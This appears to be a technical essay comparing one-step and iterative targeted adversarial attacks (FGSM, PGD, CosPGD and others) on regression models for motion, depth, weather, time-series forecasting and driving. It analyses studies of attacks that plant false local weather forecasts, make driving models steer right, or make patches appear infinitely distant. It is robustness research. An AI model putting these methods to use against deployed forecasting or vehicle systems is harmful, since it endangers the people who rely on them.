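The distances to the targets before any attack can be calculated from a failed run. When the target is no motion, the cosine loss provides no useful gradient and leaves the frames unchanged. The error in that run, 32.37 pixels, must therefore be the average motion RAFT predicts. The reversed target is twice as far away, at 64.74 pixels.

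| Target | Initial distance | Error after the attack | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motion | 32.37 | 3.54 | 28.83 |
| Reversed motion | 64.74 | 18.84 | 45.90 |

Doubling the distance to the target made the remaining error more than five times as large. The attack had the same budget in both cases, an average change of 0.5% of the colour range, and took 20 steps of the L-BFGS optimiser.

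If the attack could move the output equally far at every pixel, it would have hit the nearer target exactly, because it moved the output more than 32.37 pixels toward the further one. The remaining 3.54 pixels suggest that how far it can move the output varies between pixels and scenes, although 20 steps may also have been too few. The average distance the attack can move the output can therefore exceed the average distance to the target while many individual outputs still do not reach it.

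In both experiments, an iterative attack misses by more as the distance to the target grows. Neither experiment includes a single gradient-sign step on the same targets, so they can't show at what distance its error would start to differ from the iterative attack's.

### An experiment that varies only the distance

Comparing the attacks at different target distances would need the same model, inputs and budget throughout, with several targets for each input. The targets should be multiples of S, because a fixed shift, like the one Meng and colleagues used, would be near for a sensitive input and far for an insensitive one.

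For each input, the experimenter would compute the prediction f(x) and S, then set targets at f(x) ± kS for several values of k. The table shows the target errors to expect on a linear model, in units of S. PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 and keeps its best point.

| d/S | FGSM | FGSM with a shortened step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
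| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FGSM's error falls until d equals S and then rises, while the errors of PGD and the shortened FGSM step stay near zero until that point. A real model would depart from this pattern. If PGD beats ordinary FGSM but not the shortened step, ordinary FGSM's step was too long. If PGD also beats the shortened step, especially when d is larger than S, its extra gradients gave it a better direction.

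When the target is distant, overshoot is no longer a concern, but a poor direction still is. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted steering angle by at least 0.3. In one example, an iterated gradient-sign attack changed the angle by only 0.0731 despite a large distortion of the image. The other attacks came close to 0.3 or passed it, so the size of the threshold alone doesn't explain the failure.

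*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* already includes a partial version of this experiment for linear regression. Only the ratio d/S matters on a linear model, so increasing ε with a fixed target lowers the ratio just as moving the target closer does. A one-step attack performed about as well as an iterative one for budgets up to about 0.3, which is also where the target came within reach. According to the table, the two attacks should start to perform differently at that point.

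The choice of score can obscure which attack comes closest. Heinrich and colleagues proposed the score exp(1 − d/e), where d and e are the distances to the target before and after the attack. It falls to 0.37 if the attack halves the distance and approaches 0 if the attack hits the target. This puts near and far targets on a common scale, but the score can't exceed 1. In the first row of the table, FGSM triples the distance and scores 1, the same as an attack that does nothing. Recording whether each forecast ended above or below its target would separate the two cases.

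Adding FGSM to such an experiment takes little extra computation. For a single prediction, FGSM's attack doesn't depend on how far away the target is, so it produces the same attacked input for every target on the same side of the prediction. The same is true of Wong and colleagues' scaled depth maps, because a larger scaling in the same direction only multiplies the initial loss gradient by a constant. Two attacked images per scene, one for closer targets and one for further ones, would be enough to compute FGSM's error at every scaling they tested.

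## How does the perturbation budget change the comparison?

A larger ε increases the one-step reach S, which brings more distant targets within range. It also lets the attack move further from the point where FGSM computed its gradient, and that gradient becomes less reliable as the distance grows. On a linear model, such as the earlier one with a prediction of 2.00, only the first effect occurs.

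### The term that a single step ignores

A second-order approximation of the model shows when the gradient stops being reliable:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each input changes. FGSM uses only g. With p = sign(g), a full step toward a higher target shifts the prediction by about

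ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² pᵀHp.

Doubling the budget doubles the first term, S, but quadruples the second, so on a smooth model curvature hardly matters at small budgets and can dominate at large ones. If pᵀHp is negative, an upward step raises the output by less than S, and a downward step lowers it by more than S.

Curvature can also make the direction wrong. At the end of the step, the gradient is about g + εHp. If an entry of the gradient has changed sign during the step, the attack has pushed the corresponding input too far.

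### A curved example

Let u₁ and u₂ be the changes to two inputs, and let the prediction be

f = u₁ + u₂ − 6u₂²,

which starts at 0. The attacker wants to raise it as far as possible. At the start the gradient is (1, 1), so FGSM raises both inputs by ε. Raising u₁ always helps, but raising u₂ helps only up to 1/12, or about 0.083, where its derivative 1 − 12u₂ reaches zero. The best allowed point therefore has u₁ = ε and u₂ equal to the smaller of ε and 1/12.

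| ε | Linear estimate S | One full step | Best allowed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.142 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.242 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | −0.160 | 0.442 |

At ε = 0.05, the single step raises the prediction 15% less than expected from S, but no attack could raise it further. A shortfall from S therefore doesn't by itself show that more steps would help. At ε = 0.2, the single step achieves only two thirds of the possible increase, and at ε = 0.4 it lowers the prediction.

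Shortening the FGSM step recovers part of the loss. The highest prediction along FGSM's direction is 0.167, reached when both inputs are 1/6. Getting from there to 0.442 requires recomputing the gradient. Ten PGD steps of ε/10 end at 0.4416, because u₁ keeps rising while u₂ alternates between 0.08 and 0.12.

An attacker can estimate the best length for a sign step from just two gradients. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derive such a rule for training image classifiers. If g' is the gradient after a trial step of size α, the best length on a quadratic function is

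α / (1 − pᵀg'/‖g‖₁),

up to whatever maximum the budget sets. If the denominator is zero or negative, the attacker should use the maximum. In the example, a trial step of 0.05 gives g' = (1, 0.4), and the formula gives 0.05/(1 − 0.7) = 1/6, the correct answer. Their training method replaces the α in the numerator with a fixed constant to save computation.

With ε = 8/255, their rule set the length to its maximum almost throughout training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but kept adjusting it on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. So the same budget can be small enough for a linear approximation on one dataset and too large on another.

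### The same model with a nearby target

Now suppose the attacker wants a prediction of exactly 0.05.

| ε | Prediction after one full step | Target error | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.110 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.160 | 0.210 | 0 |

FGSM overshoots the target once ε exceeds 0.027. Its direction remains the best one until ε reaches 0.083, so between these two budgets the only problem is that the step is too long. The shortened step changes each input by 0.025 whenever ε is at least that large, and it produces an output of 0.046, an error of 0.004.

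FGSM's small error at ε = 0.3 is a coincidence. The prediction rises past the target, then curvature brings it almost back to the target by the end of the step. Someone who tested only this budget would conclude that FGSM is accurate.

A real model's accuracy can also vary erratically with the budget. Teymourian and colleagues trained a classifier on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255 and then attacked it with FGSM at other budgets. Its accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, in which the model learns to resist steps of a particular length but remains vulnerable to other perturbations in the allowed region. When this happens, accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero.

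### How to tell whether a budget is too large for one step

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures curvature as the largest gap, within the perturbation budget, between a classifier's loss and the first-order estimate of that loss. A larger budget can increase this gap but never reduce it.

For an attack with a numeric target, the measure should use the prediction instead of the loss. Squared error is curved even if the model is perfectly linear, and its first-order estimate is then wrong by up to S². Applied to the prediction, the measure is

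γ(ε) = max |f(x + δ) − f(x) − g · δ| over all allowed δ.

In the curved example, γ is 6ε², which equals 15% of S at ε = 0.05, 30% at 0.1, 60% at 0.2 and 120% at 0.4. Finding the exact maximum on a large network takes a search, but the attacker can get a lower bound with one extra prediction by taking the FGSM step and subtracting the shift that S predicts from the shift that actually occurs.

Training affects how quickly γ grows. The loss surface became more linear when the researchers used more PGD steps to generate training examples. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) also reports that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, and that simple attacks on the resulting classifiers work about as well as complex ones. FGSM's direction should therefore stay good up to a larger budget on such a model. But Teymourian and colleagues' results show that training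 on single-step examples can have the opposite effect, so knowing that a model was adversarially trained isn't enough to predict how FGSM will compare with PGD.

### Six forecasting models under a growing budget

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* varied the budget in targeted attacks on large forecasting models. These models train on many different time series beforehand so they can forecast a new one without further training. The study tested TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS on eight datasets, which include records of electricity use, solar power, road traffic, sales and births. In the main experiments, each model forecast from the previous 128 values.

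The researchers built each target from the model's forecast by halving or doubling it, flipping its sign, adding a drift, or adding an offset to only a quarter or half of it. The attack could change at most a fraction r of the values, each by no more than ε. The researchers tested 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for both ε and r.

On a linear model with a single output, the reach under these two limits is ε times the sum of the largest absolute gradients, taken over as many inputs as r allows. Doubling ε therefore doubles the reach, while doubling r usually adds less because the attacker has already used the most influential inputs. In this study, those were mostly the values just before the forecast.

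PGD took 300 steps of 0.05, a total of 15, which is far more than needed to cross the allowed region. It could attack only four of the models, because Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert numbers into discrete categories, which blocks the usual gradients. The study also used SimBA, a search without gradients. It tries a small change in a random direction, then the opposite change if the first doesn't help, and keeps a change only if it improves the objective.

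The score is the fraction by which the attack reduces the forecast's distance to the target. A score of 1 means the forecast matches the target, 0 means no progress, and a negative score means the forecast ended further from the target than it began. The table averages the scores over datasets and all combinations of ε and r.

| Target | TimesFM, PGD | Moirai, PGD | UniTS, PGD | TimeMoE, PGD | TimeMoE, SimBA |
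|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipped | 0.578 | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.225 | 0.416 |
| Doubled | 0.618 | 0.323 | −0.007 | −0.021 | 0.379 |
| Halved | 0.697 | 0.595 | −0.757 | −0.131 | 0.599 |
| Smaller drift | 0.775 | 0.604 | −0.172 | 0.145 | 0.538 |
| Larger drift | 0.796 | 0.637 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.460 |
| Offset on last half | 0.465 | 0.117 | −2.610 | −1.537 | −0.193 |
| Offset on last quarter | 0.294 | 0.013 | −6.162 | −3.755 | −0.899 |

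PGD steered TimesFM toward every kind of target. On UniTS, relative to the shift each target required, it did best with the most distant of the three scaled targets and worst with the nearest. Flipping the forecast's sign requires a shift of twice the forecast's size, doubling the forecast requires a shift of its full size, and halving it requires a shift of half its size. The errors that remained on UniTS were about 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 times the forecast's size, respectively, so PGD left nearly the same error however close the target was.

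The offsets show the same pattern. Halving the width of a constant offset halves the original distance to the target. On UniTS, the remaining error was 3.6 times the original distance when the offset covered the last half of the forecast and 7.2 times when it covered the last quarter, so the absolute error was again almost the same.

An attack that kept whichever point scored best on this measure, including the original input, could never score below zero. The negative values therefore come from the attack or the scoring and don't measure how robust UniTS is.

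The scoring is probably part of the problem. SimBA keeps only changes that improve its objective, yet it scored −5.066 on UniTS for the offset on the last quarter. Its objective must therefore have differed from the reported score, which uses absolute error. If SimBA had minimised squared error, it could have reduced a large error on a quarter of the forecast by spreading smaller errors over the rest. But for a constant offset this can at most double the total absolute error, which gives a score of −1, so something else must account for most of the drop to −5.066.

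### Why a larger budget can seem to hurt

As the budget grew, the targeted attacks in this study came closer to their targets, then stopped improving. At still larger budgets, some ended further from their targets, which the researchers attribute to "oversteering". The untargeted attacks kept doing more damage as the budget grew, as expected, since they have no target to overshoot.

Progress naturally levels off once an attack reaches the target, because a larger perturbation budget can't bring the output any closer. When the model has many outputs, progress may also level off earlier because no allowed input produces the whole target.

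Every input that satisfies ε = 0.5 also satisfies ε = 1, so the smallest possible target error can't increase with the budget. If an attack oversteers and does worse at ε = 1, the cause must be the search or a difference between the loss it minimises and the score.

In the curved example, a larger budget can leave PGD with a larger error. Suppose PGD uses a step size of 0.05 and a target output of 0.05. At ε = 0.025, the projection cuts the first step in half. The prediction lands at 0.046 and stays there, because the projection undoes any further steps past the edge of the budget. At ε = 0.05, the full first step takes the prediction to 0.085, the second brings it back to 0, and the attack repeats this cycle. After 300 steps it is back at the original input with an error of 0.05, compared with 0.004 at half the budget.

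Keeping the best point reduces the error at the larger budget to only 0.035. The smaller budget did better because its projection happened to shorten the step to almost the right length.

The steps in the foundation model study were at most a fifth of ε, so the projection wouldn't have shortened the first step from the original input. A small budget could still have helped the attack later in the run by limiting how far the inputs drift. Over 300 sign steps, even inputs with little influence can move as far as the budget allows, and on a curved model this may take the attack into a region where it makes less progress.

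Scaling the step size with the budget causes a different problem, a loss of precision. On a linear model, doubling both doubles the distance by which the best point can miss a reachable target. Fixed steps avoid this, but the attacker needs more of them to use a larger budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the same rule of thumb for classifiers, that the number of iterations needed is generally proportional to the budget divided by the step size.

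An experimenter can separate the effect of the budget from that of the search by running the budgets in increasing order and starting each run from the best input found at the previous budget. If each run also keeps its best input, judged by the reported score, the target error can't rise as the budget grows. If an attack had performed worse at larger budgets but no longer does under this procedure, the search caused the decline.

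Carlini and colleagues write that if success falls as the budget grows, "the attack is likely flawed". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also states that success should rise steadily with the budget. Both statements are about classifiers. The rule also holds for an iterative attack with a numeric target, but not for FGSM, which overshoots the target by more as the budget grows, even on a linear model with perfect gradients.

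### TimeMoE and the limits of gradients

On TimeMoE, the gradient-free search SimBA beat PGD for every target in the table and in the untargeted attacks on all eight datasets. PGD increased TimeMoE's forecast error by 4% to 81%, depending on the dataset, while SimBA increased it by 37% to 160%. On TimesFM, PGD was much stronger, adding 15 to 49 times the original error, while SimBA added one to four times.

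SimBA found more damaging inputs within the same limits, so PGD's weak results on TimeMoE make the model look more robust than it is. In the untargeted attacks, PGD must have followed poor gradients or become stuck, because overshoot can't explain those results.

TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each input to a few of many specialised subnetworks. The study suggests that the router disrupts the gradients, and cites *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022). But that paper offers a different explanation, showing that a mixture of experts can have a smaller Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the output changes with the input. In the best case, E experts reduce it by a factor of √E, so 16 experts would make the model a quarter as sensitive. This would weaken SimBA as well as PGD, so it doesn't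 explain why SimBA did better.

Puigcerver and colleagues also observe that when the router selects only some of the experts, a tiny change in the input can switch the selection and make the output jump. This fits the results more closely. The gradient describes only the experts currently in use, so it does not capture the jump, whereas SimBA measures the output after each change. A larger ε may bring more of these switching points within reach, which would widen the gap between the two attacks.

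Such jumps may not be large in TimeMoE. In Puigcerver and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, attacks often changed which experts the model used, but the models were more robust than ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. Starting PGD from SimBA's best input would help show what went wrong. If PGD then made further progress, it probably got stuck in its original run.

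### More evidence on the budget

The number of inputs matters as much as ε. The researchers let the attack alter half the input values. When they lengthened the input from 128 to 512 values, the attack could change 256 values instead of 64, and the forecast error under PGD rose more than sevenfold. If the average gradient had stayed the same, S would have grown only fourfold, so the model must also have become more sensitive or more curved in the directions that PGD used.

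The study's December 2025 revision reports that attacks made for one model had little effect on others, and that fine-tuning on adversarial examples made the models much more robust. If fine-tuning also reduces curvature, as adversarial training does in classifiers, a single step might be about as effective as PGD at larger budgets on the fine-tuned models.

The foundation model study doesn't include FGSM. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) compared FGSM with the basic iterative method and PGD on TimesFM, and found that the damage increased from FGSM to PGD. But the attacks were untargeted and used a single budget of 0.2, so the result can't show at what budget the extra steps begin to matter.

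### Comparing budgets in different units

Suppose an attacker may change each temperature by 0.5°C, and that temperatures in the data have a standard deviation of 5°C and range from −10°C to 40°C. Researchers could report this budget in at least four ways:

| Unit | Calculation | Reported budget |
|---|---|---|
| Raw units | none | 0.5°C |
| Standard deviations | 0.5 / 5 | 0.1 |
| Share of the range | 0.5 / 50 | 0.01 |
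| Share of the variance | 0.5² / 5² | 0.01 |

A budget given as a share of the variance is the squared change divided by the variance, so its square root is the budget in standard deviations. A share of 0.04 allows a change of 0.2 standard deviations, twice what a share of 0.01 allows. A reader who mistakes 0.04 for a budget in standard deviations would underestimate the allowed change by a factor of five.

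Multiplying the variance by a constant to get ε is a mistake. The variance in this example is 25, so a tenth of it would allow a change of 2.5°C. In Fahrenheit, the same data have a standard deviation of 9 and a variance of 81. A tenth of that variance would allow a change of 8.1°F, or 4.5°C, so the attack becomes stronger only because the units changed.

Budgets of the same size can allow more damage to images in one dataset than in another. Carlini and colleagues note that, when pixel values range from 0 to 1, people can often still read a handwritten digit after changes of 0.3 per pixel, while changes of 0.2 make most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey.

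Neither the one-step reach S nor the curvature measure γ depends on the input units. In the load forecasting example, S is 24 megawatts whether the attacker works in degrees or in standard deviations, because the budget shrinks from 0.5 degrees to 0.1 standard deviations while each gradient grows from 2 megawatts per degree to 10 megawatts per standard deviation. If studies reported d/S and γ/S alongside ε, readers could see whether a target was within linear reach and how far the model departed from linearity.

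Comparing perturbation budgets takes extra care when models normalise each input window separately. TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai all subtract a mean from the input and divide by a standard deviation, then reverse the operation on the forecast. A change of 0.5°C is therefore 0.1 standard deviations in a window where the standard deviation is 5°C, but 0.5 in a window where it is 1°C.

This normalisation also means that an attacker who can raise every past value by ε can raise the whole forecast by at least ε, however robust the network inside is. Adding the same amount to every input value leaves the normalised input unchanged, and reversing the normalisation adds that amount to the forecast.

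## What changes when the output is a sequence, a map or several numbers?

Many regression models predict more than one number. A day-ahead price forecast has 24 outputs, and a depth map has one for every pixel. On a linear model with one output, a single gradient-sign step of the right length does as well as any attack within the budget. This is no longer true with several outputs, because the attacker may have to change some inputs more than others.

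### How the target affects the direction

Let J be the table of output gradients, with one row for each output and one column for each input. If the loss is the squared error summed over the outputs, its gradient is

∇L = 2Jᵀ(f(x) − y'),

so the FGSM step becomes

x' = x − ε · sign(Jᵀ(f(x) − y')).

The loss gradient is the sum of each output's gradient multiplied by that output's gap from its target. With only one output, the sign function discards the size of the gap. With several, doubling every gap still leaves the FGSM step unchanged, but increasing just one can reverse the direction in which FGSM moves an input.

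Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand in a northern and a southern region from two inputs, with

J = [[1, 1], [1, −0.5]].

Raising the first input raises both forecasts equally. Raising the second input raises the northern forecast and lowers the southern one by half as much. If an attacker wants both forecasts to rise by 0.1, FGSM raises both inputs. If the attacker wants the southern forecast to rise by 0.3 instead, the second input's entry becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.05, and FGSM lowers that input.

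### Raising one forecast and leaving the other alone

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the attacker wants to raise the northern forecast by 0.1 without changing the southern one. Only the northern forecast differs from its target at the start, so the southern one contributes nothing to the gradient. FGSM raises both inputs by 0.1. The northern forecast then rises by 0.2, twice the intended amount, and the southern forecast rises by 0.05.

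The exact answer is to raise the first input by 0.033 and the second by 0.067. Both changes are within the budget, but a sign step of any length can't produce them because it changes both inputs by the same amount. The table gives the straight-line distance between the two forecasts and their targets.

| Attack | Input changes | Northern forecast | Southern forecast | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
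| None | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| FGSM, full step | 0.1, 0.1 | +0.2 | +0.05 | 0.112 |
| FGSM, best step length | 0.047, 0.047 | +0.094 | +0.024 | 0.024 |
| PGD, three steps of 0.025 | 0.025, 0.075 | +0.1 | −0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Exact answer | 0.033, 0.067 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |

PGD's first two steps raise both inputs, which brings the northern forecast to its target but leaves the southern one 0.025 too high. Only the southern forecast now misses its target, so the loss gradient changes sign for the first input. The third step therefore lowers the first input and raises the second. The effects of these two changes cancel in the northern forecast, while both changes lower the southern one.

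After that, the southern forecast alternates between 0.025 too high and 0.0125 too low. Each time the attacker halves the step size, the smaller of these errors halves too. An attacker who can choose the length of every step needs only two steps. A step of 0.05 raises both inputs, and then a step of 0.0167 lowers the first input and raises the second.

The model is linear, so J never changes. PGD improves on the single step because the gaps change relative to each other, which can't happen when there is only one gap.

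The one-step reach S also becomes less informative, because an attacker may be able to push each output to its target separately but not all of them at once. In this example, S is 0.2 for the northern forecast and 0.15 for the southern one, so the attacker can raise either by 0.15. Raising both by 0.15 would require changing the first input by 0.15, which exceeds the budget.

### A false forecast for one city

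In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues studied how to change the forecast in one place on a weather map with thousands of outputs while leaving the rest of the map unchanged.

The attacks targeted two models. CLCRN predicts the next 12 days of temperature or rainfall at 1,320 points across North America. FourCastNet, adapted for the experiment, predicts three days of temperature or solar radiation at 2,048 points around the world.

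Each target was identical to the model's own forecast except for a local change. For temperature, the target was 9 to 10 degrees warmer or colder at a chosen place and time, with smaller changes at nearby times. The CLCRN targets changed the forecast for one of ten large US cities, and the FourCastNet targets changed it at a random point and its eight neighbours.

The attacks could change each input value by up to 2.5 standard deviations, and the iterative ones ran for 1,000 to 2,000 steps. The researchers separately summed the absolute errors inside and outside the target area. The table gives both sums for temperature, in standard deviations.

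| Attack | CLCRN: inside | CLCRN: outside | FourCastNet: inside | FourCastNet: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.22 | 288 | 37.6 | 6,237 |
| FGSM | 0.75 | 1,496 | 21.3 | 3,003 |
| PGD | 0.41 | 9.7 | 0.69 | 36.6 |
| PGD on selected locations | 0.42 | 8.1 | 6.09 | 52.4 |
| Adam | 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.63 | 14.5 |
| FABLE | 0.37 | 1.3 | 3.05 | 21.6 |

FGSM's error inside the CLCRN target area is less than twice PGD's, but its error outside is about 150 times PGD's. Deng and colleagues say FGSM does poorly because a one-step attack "remains far from converging to the desired target". The derivation above gives a more specific reason. At the original input, every forecast outside the target area already equals its target, so the first gradient contains no information about how the step will affect those forecasts. The sign function then changes every input by the same amount, including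 weather readings thousands of kilometres from the city.

The side effects create gaps outside the target area. PGD's later gradients include these gaps, so later steps can correct them, as the third step did for the southern forecast in the two-region example.

FGSM may have succeeded within the target city. In a separate test with a heavy penalty on input changes, FABLE barely altered the input and left an error of 2.05 there. The original error was therefore probably at least about 2, which FGSM would have reduced to 0.75. But over the whole map, FGSM increased the total distance to the target several hundredfold.

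This happened even though FGSM's step was apparently only 4% of the permitted 2.5 standard deviations, judging by its average input change of exactly 0.1 in both temperature experiments. The CLCRN forecast outside the city changed by a similar amount, about 0.09 standard deviations per output.

The correction was expensive. In a timing test, FGSM took about 2 seconds on CLCRN, while 500 steps of PGD took 499 seconds.

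Restricting PGD to the three quarters of locations with the most influence on the loss gave mixed results. On CLCRN, this slightly reduced the error outside the target area. On FourCastNet, it increased the error outside the target area and made the error inside almost nine times as large. The excluded inputs have little influence on the initial loss, but the attack may have to change them later to cancel side effects.

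The FABLE attack uses the Adam optimiser and steers the input changes toward fine detail, so that large-scale weather patterns stay intact. It had the smallest error outside the target area in three of the four experiments. The exception was FourCastNet's temperature forecast, where the plain Adam attack did better both inside and outside the target area.

None of the attacks moved the rainfall predictions much closer to their targets. Most of these targets were extreme, between the 95th percentile and the highest rainfall in the data. The error inside the target area was 69.0 with random noise, 70.8 with FGSM and 63.0 with PGD. If noise left the error near its original value, PGD reduced it by only about a tenth. For solar radiation, whose targets were easier to reach, FGSM left an error of 35.5 and PGD only 1.6.

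### Why a larger budget can raise the error elsewhere

Deng and colleagues also varied the budget ε when attacking CLCRN's rainfall forecasts. As ε grew, the iterative attacks came closer to the target inside the chosen area but caused larger errors outside it.

Outside the targeted part of the output, the error starts at zero, so any change to those forecasts increases it. With a small budget, the attack can't change much anywhere. A larger budget lets it move the targeted forecasts closer to their targets. Under a squared-error loss, it will add some error outside if that reduces the total.

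This trade can look very different when the researcher adds up absolute errors. Suppose an attack closes a gap of 0.25 at one output inside the target area and shifts 15,000 outputs outside it by 0.001 each. The squared error falls by 0.0625 inside and rises by only 0.015 outside, so the loss goes down. But the sum of absolute errors falls by only 0.25 inside and rises by 15 outside.

The two-region example shows that the error outside doesn't have to keep rising. Treat the northern forecast as the target area and the southern one as everything else. For the attack with the smallest squared error at each budget, the errors are:

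| ε | Northern error (inside) | Southern error (outside) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.067 | 0 | 0 |

At small ε, the attack reduces the error in the north but increases it in the south. Once ε exceeds 0.04, the perturbation can be large enough to reduce both errors.

The weather attacks may not have reached that point, since the rainfall targets were so far away. Their step size may also have contributed. The researchers set it to 2ε/N for N steps, so a larger budget also meant longer steps. Each PGD step changes every input by the full step size, even if the input barely affects the loss, and this keeps disturbing forecasts far from the target area. Adam averages recent gradients, so its steps shrink when the gradients keep changing sign. This would help explain why, for temperature, Adam did about as well as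 PGD inside the target area but had less than half of PGD's error outside it. Raising ε with a fixed step size would separate the effect of a larger budget from that of longer steps.

Local targets also caused trouble for some of the attacks on time-series foundation models.

When the target covers the whole map, there is no area outside it to damage. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) reports targeted attacks on networks that estimate motion between video frames. The attacks were tested on ten pairs of street images with four limits on perturbation size, from 0.002 to 0.02. The estimated motion came closer to the target as the limit increased.

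### How many steps does a motion map need?

*CosPGD* directly compares step counts on a map with a numeric target. Agnihotri and colleagues ran ordinary PGD and their weighted version, CosPGD, against RAFT with no motion as the target, using KITTI street scenes and frames from the animated film Sintel. The table gives the average distance to the target in pixels.

| Steps | KITTI: PGD | KITTI: CosPGD | Sintel: PGD | Sintel: CosPGD |
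|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

On KITTI, the attacked prediction's distance from the target and its distance from the original prediction add up to about 32 pixels in every run. So the original prediction was probably about 32 pixels from the target, and the attacks moved it almost straight toward the target. Three steps closed roughly 35% of the distance. Forty steps closed about 77% with PGD and 85% with CosPGD.

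Part of the early improvement may come from the values moving farther, not from new gradients. Both attacks start from a random point and move each colour value by 0.01 per step, staying within about 0.031 of the original. A value that starts at the wrong edge of this range needs seven steps to reach the other edge, so every value has had time to cross by the tenth step. The improvements after that, from 10.5 to 7.3 pixels with PGD and from 9.0 to 4.8 with CosPGD, must come from better directions or from settling closer to the target.

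On Sintel, PGD and CosPGD were almost equal with up to five steps. PGD stopped improving after 20 steps while CosPGD continued to improve, so a comparison at five steps would have missed most of CosPGD's advantage.

### What CosPGD changes

Ordinary PGD sums the loss over all pixels and steps against the gradient of that sum. It can reduce the sum by moving some pixels' predictions toward the target while others barely change. CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by a weight that is meant to be small near the target and large far from it. After 40 steps on KITTI, CosPGD had brought more pixels very close to zero motion than PGD had, and its worst remaining errors were much smaller.

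To get the weight, Agnihotri and colleagues first apply the softmax function to the predicted motion and to the target. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The weight is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares, so identical shares give a weight of zero.

This formula is flawed for numeric targets because softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers in a list. A pixel's motion has a horizontal and a vertical part. Softmax gives the same shares, (0.5, 0.5), for a target of no motion, (0, 0), and a motion of (5, 5). The formula would therefore give a pixel with the second motion a weight of zero, even though its motion is about seven pixels from the target. A motion of (10, 0) would get a weight of about 0.29, close to the maximum for this target. CosPGD still worked well on RAFT, perhaps because few pixels have equal horizontal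 and vertical motion.

The problem is worse for a depth map. Each pixel has only one number, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. If the attacker applied the formula separately to each pixel, every weight would be zero and the attack would have no gradient. A weight based on the size of the remaining gap would avoid this, and squared error already provides such a weight to some extent.

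### Recent attacks on motion and depth

Recent studies of motion and depth networks often test attacks with only one fixed number of steps, and many only try to maximise the error. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) tests a defence for motion estimation against an untargeted PGD attack with ten steps. The *DispBench* benchmark of Agnihotri and colleagues includes FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, Auto-PGD and CosPGD. All five attacks can aim at a chosen target, so researchers could use them to compare single-step and iterative attacks on the same depth networks.

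*DepthVanish* (2025) uses a numeric target for one region of the output. It places a patch in a scene and tries to make a stereo network predict zero disparity there. Disparity is the horizontal shift of a point between the left and right camera images. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so zero disparity means infinite depth.

The choice of output unit matters when an attack's target is zero disparity, which corresponds to infinite depth. Suppose depth in metres equals 400 divided by disparity in pixels, so a disparity of 40 pixels means a depth of 10 metres. An attack that lowers the disparity to 4 pixels makes the patch appear 100 metres away, and one that lowers it to 2 pixels makes it appear 200 metres away. The second attack's distance from the target is half the first's when measured in disparity, but both distances are infinite when measured in metres.

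### Balancing steering and speed

A related problem arises when a model's outputs have different units. Suppose an attack on a self-driving model minimises the squared error in steering plus the squared error in speed. Measuring steering in degrees instead of radians multiplies both its gap and its gradient by about 57, so steering's contribution to the loss gradient grows by a factor of about 3,300, although the car and the target are the same. On a model with one output, changing the unit would not change a sign step.

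*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) adjusted this balance during the attack. It attacked three driving models that predict steering and acceleration from camera images, to make the car steer further right and accelerate more, without an exact target for either.

The same input change also had to work on every frame of a video, which made the attack harder. The 14 videos had 15 to 66 frames each, so one change had to affect 30 to 132 outputs at once.

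The attack starts with equal weights for steering and acceleration. At each step, it adjusts them as follows:

1. It divides each objective's current loss by its initial loss. A high ratio means that the objective has made little progress.
2. It divides each ratio by the average of the two, then raises the result to the tenth power.
3. It multiplies this number by the average size of the two weighted gradients to get a desired gradient size for each objective.
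4. It moves each weight slightly toward the value that would produce the desired size, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

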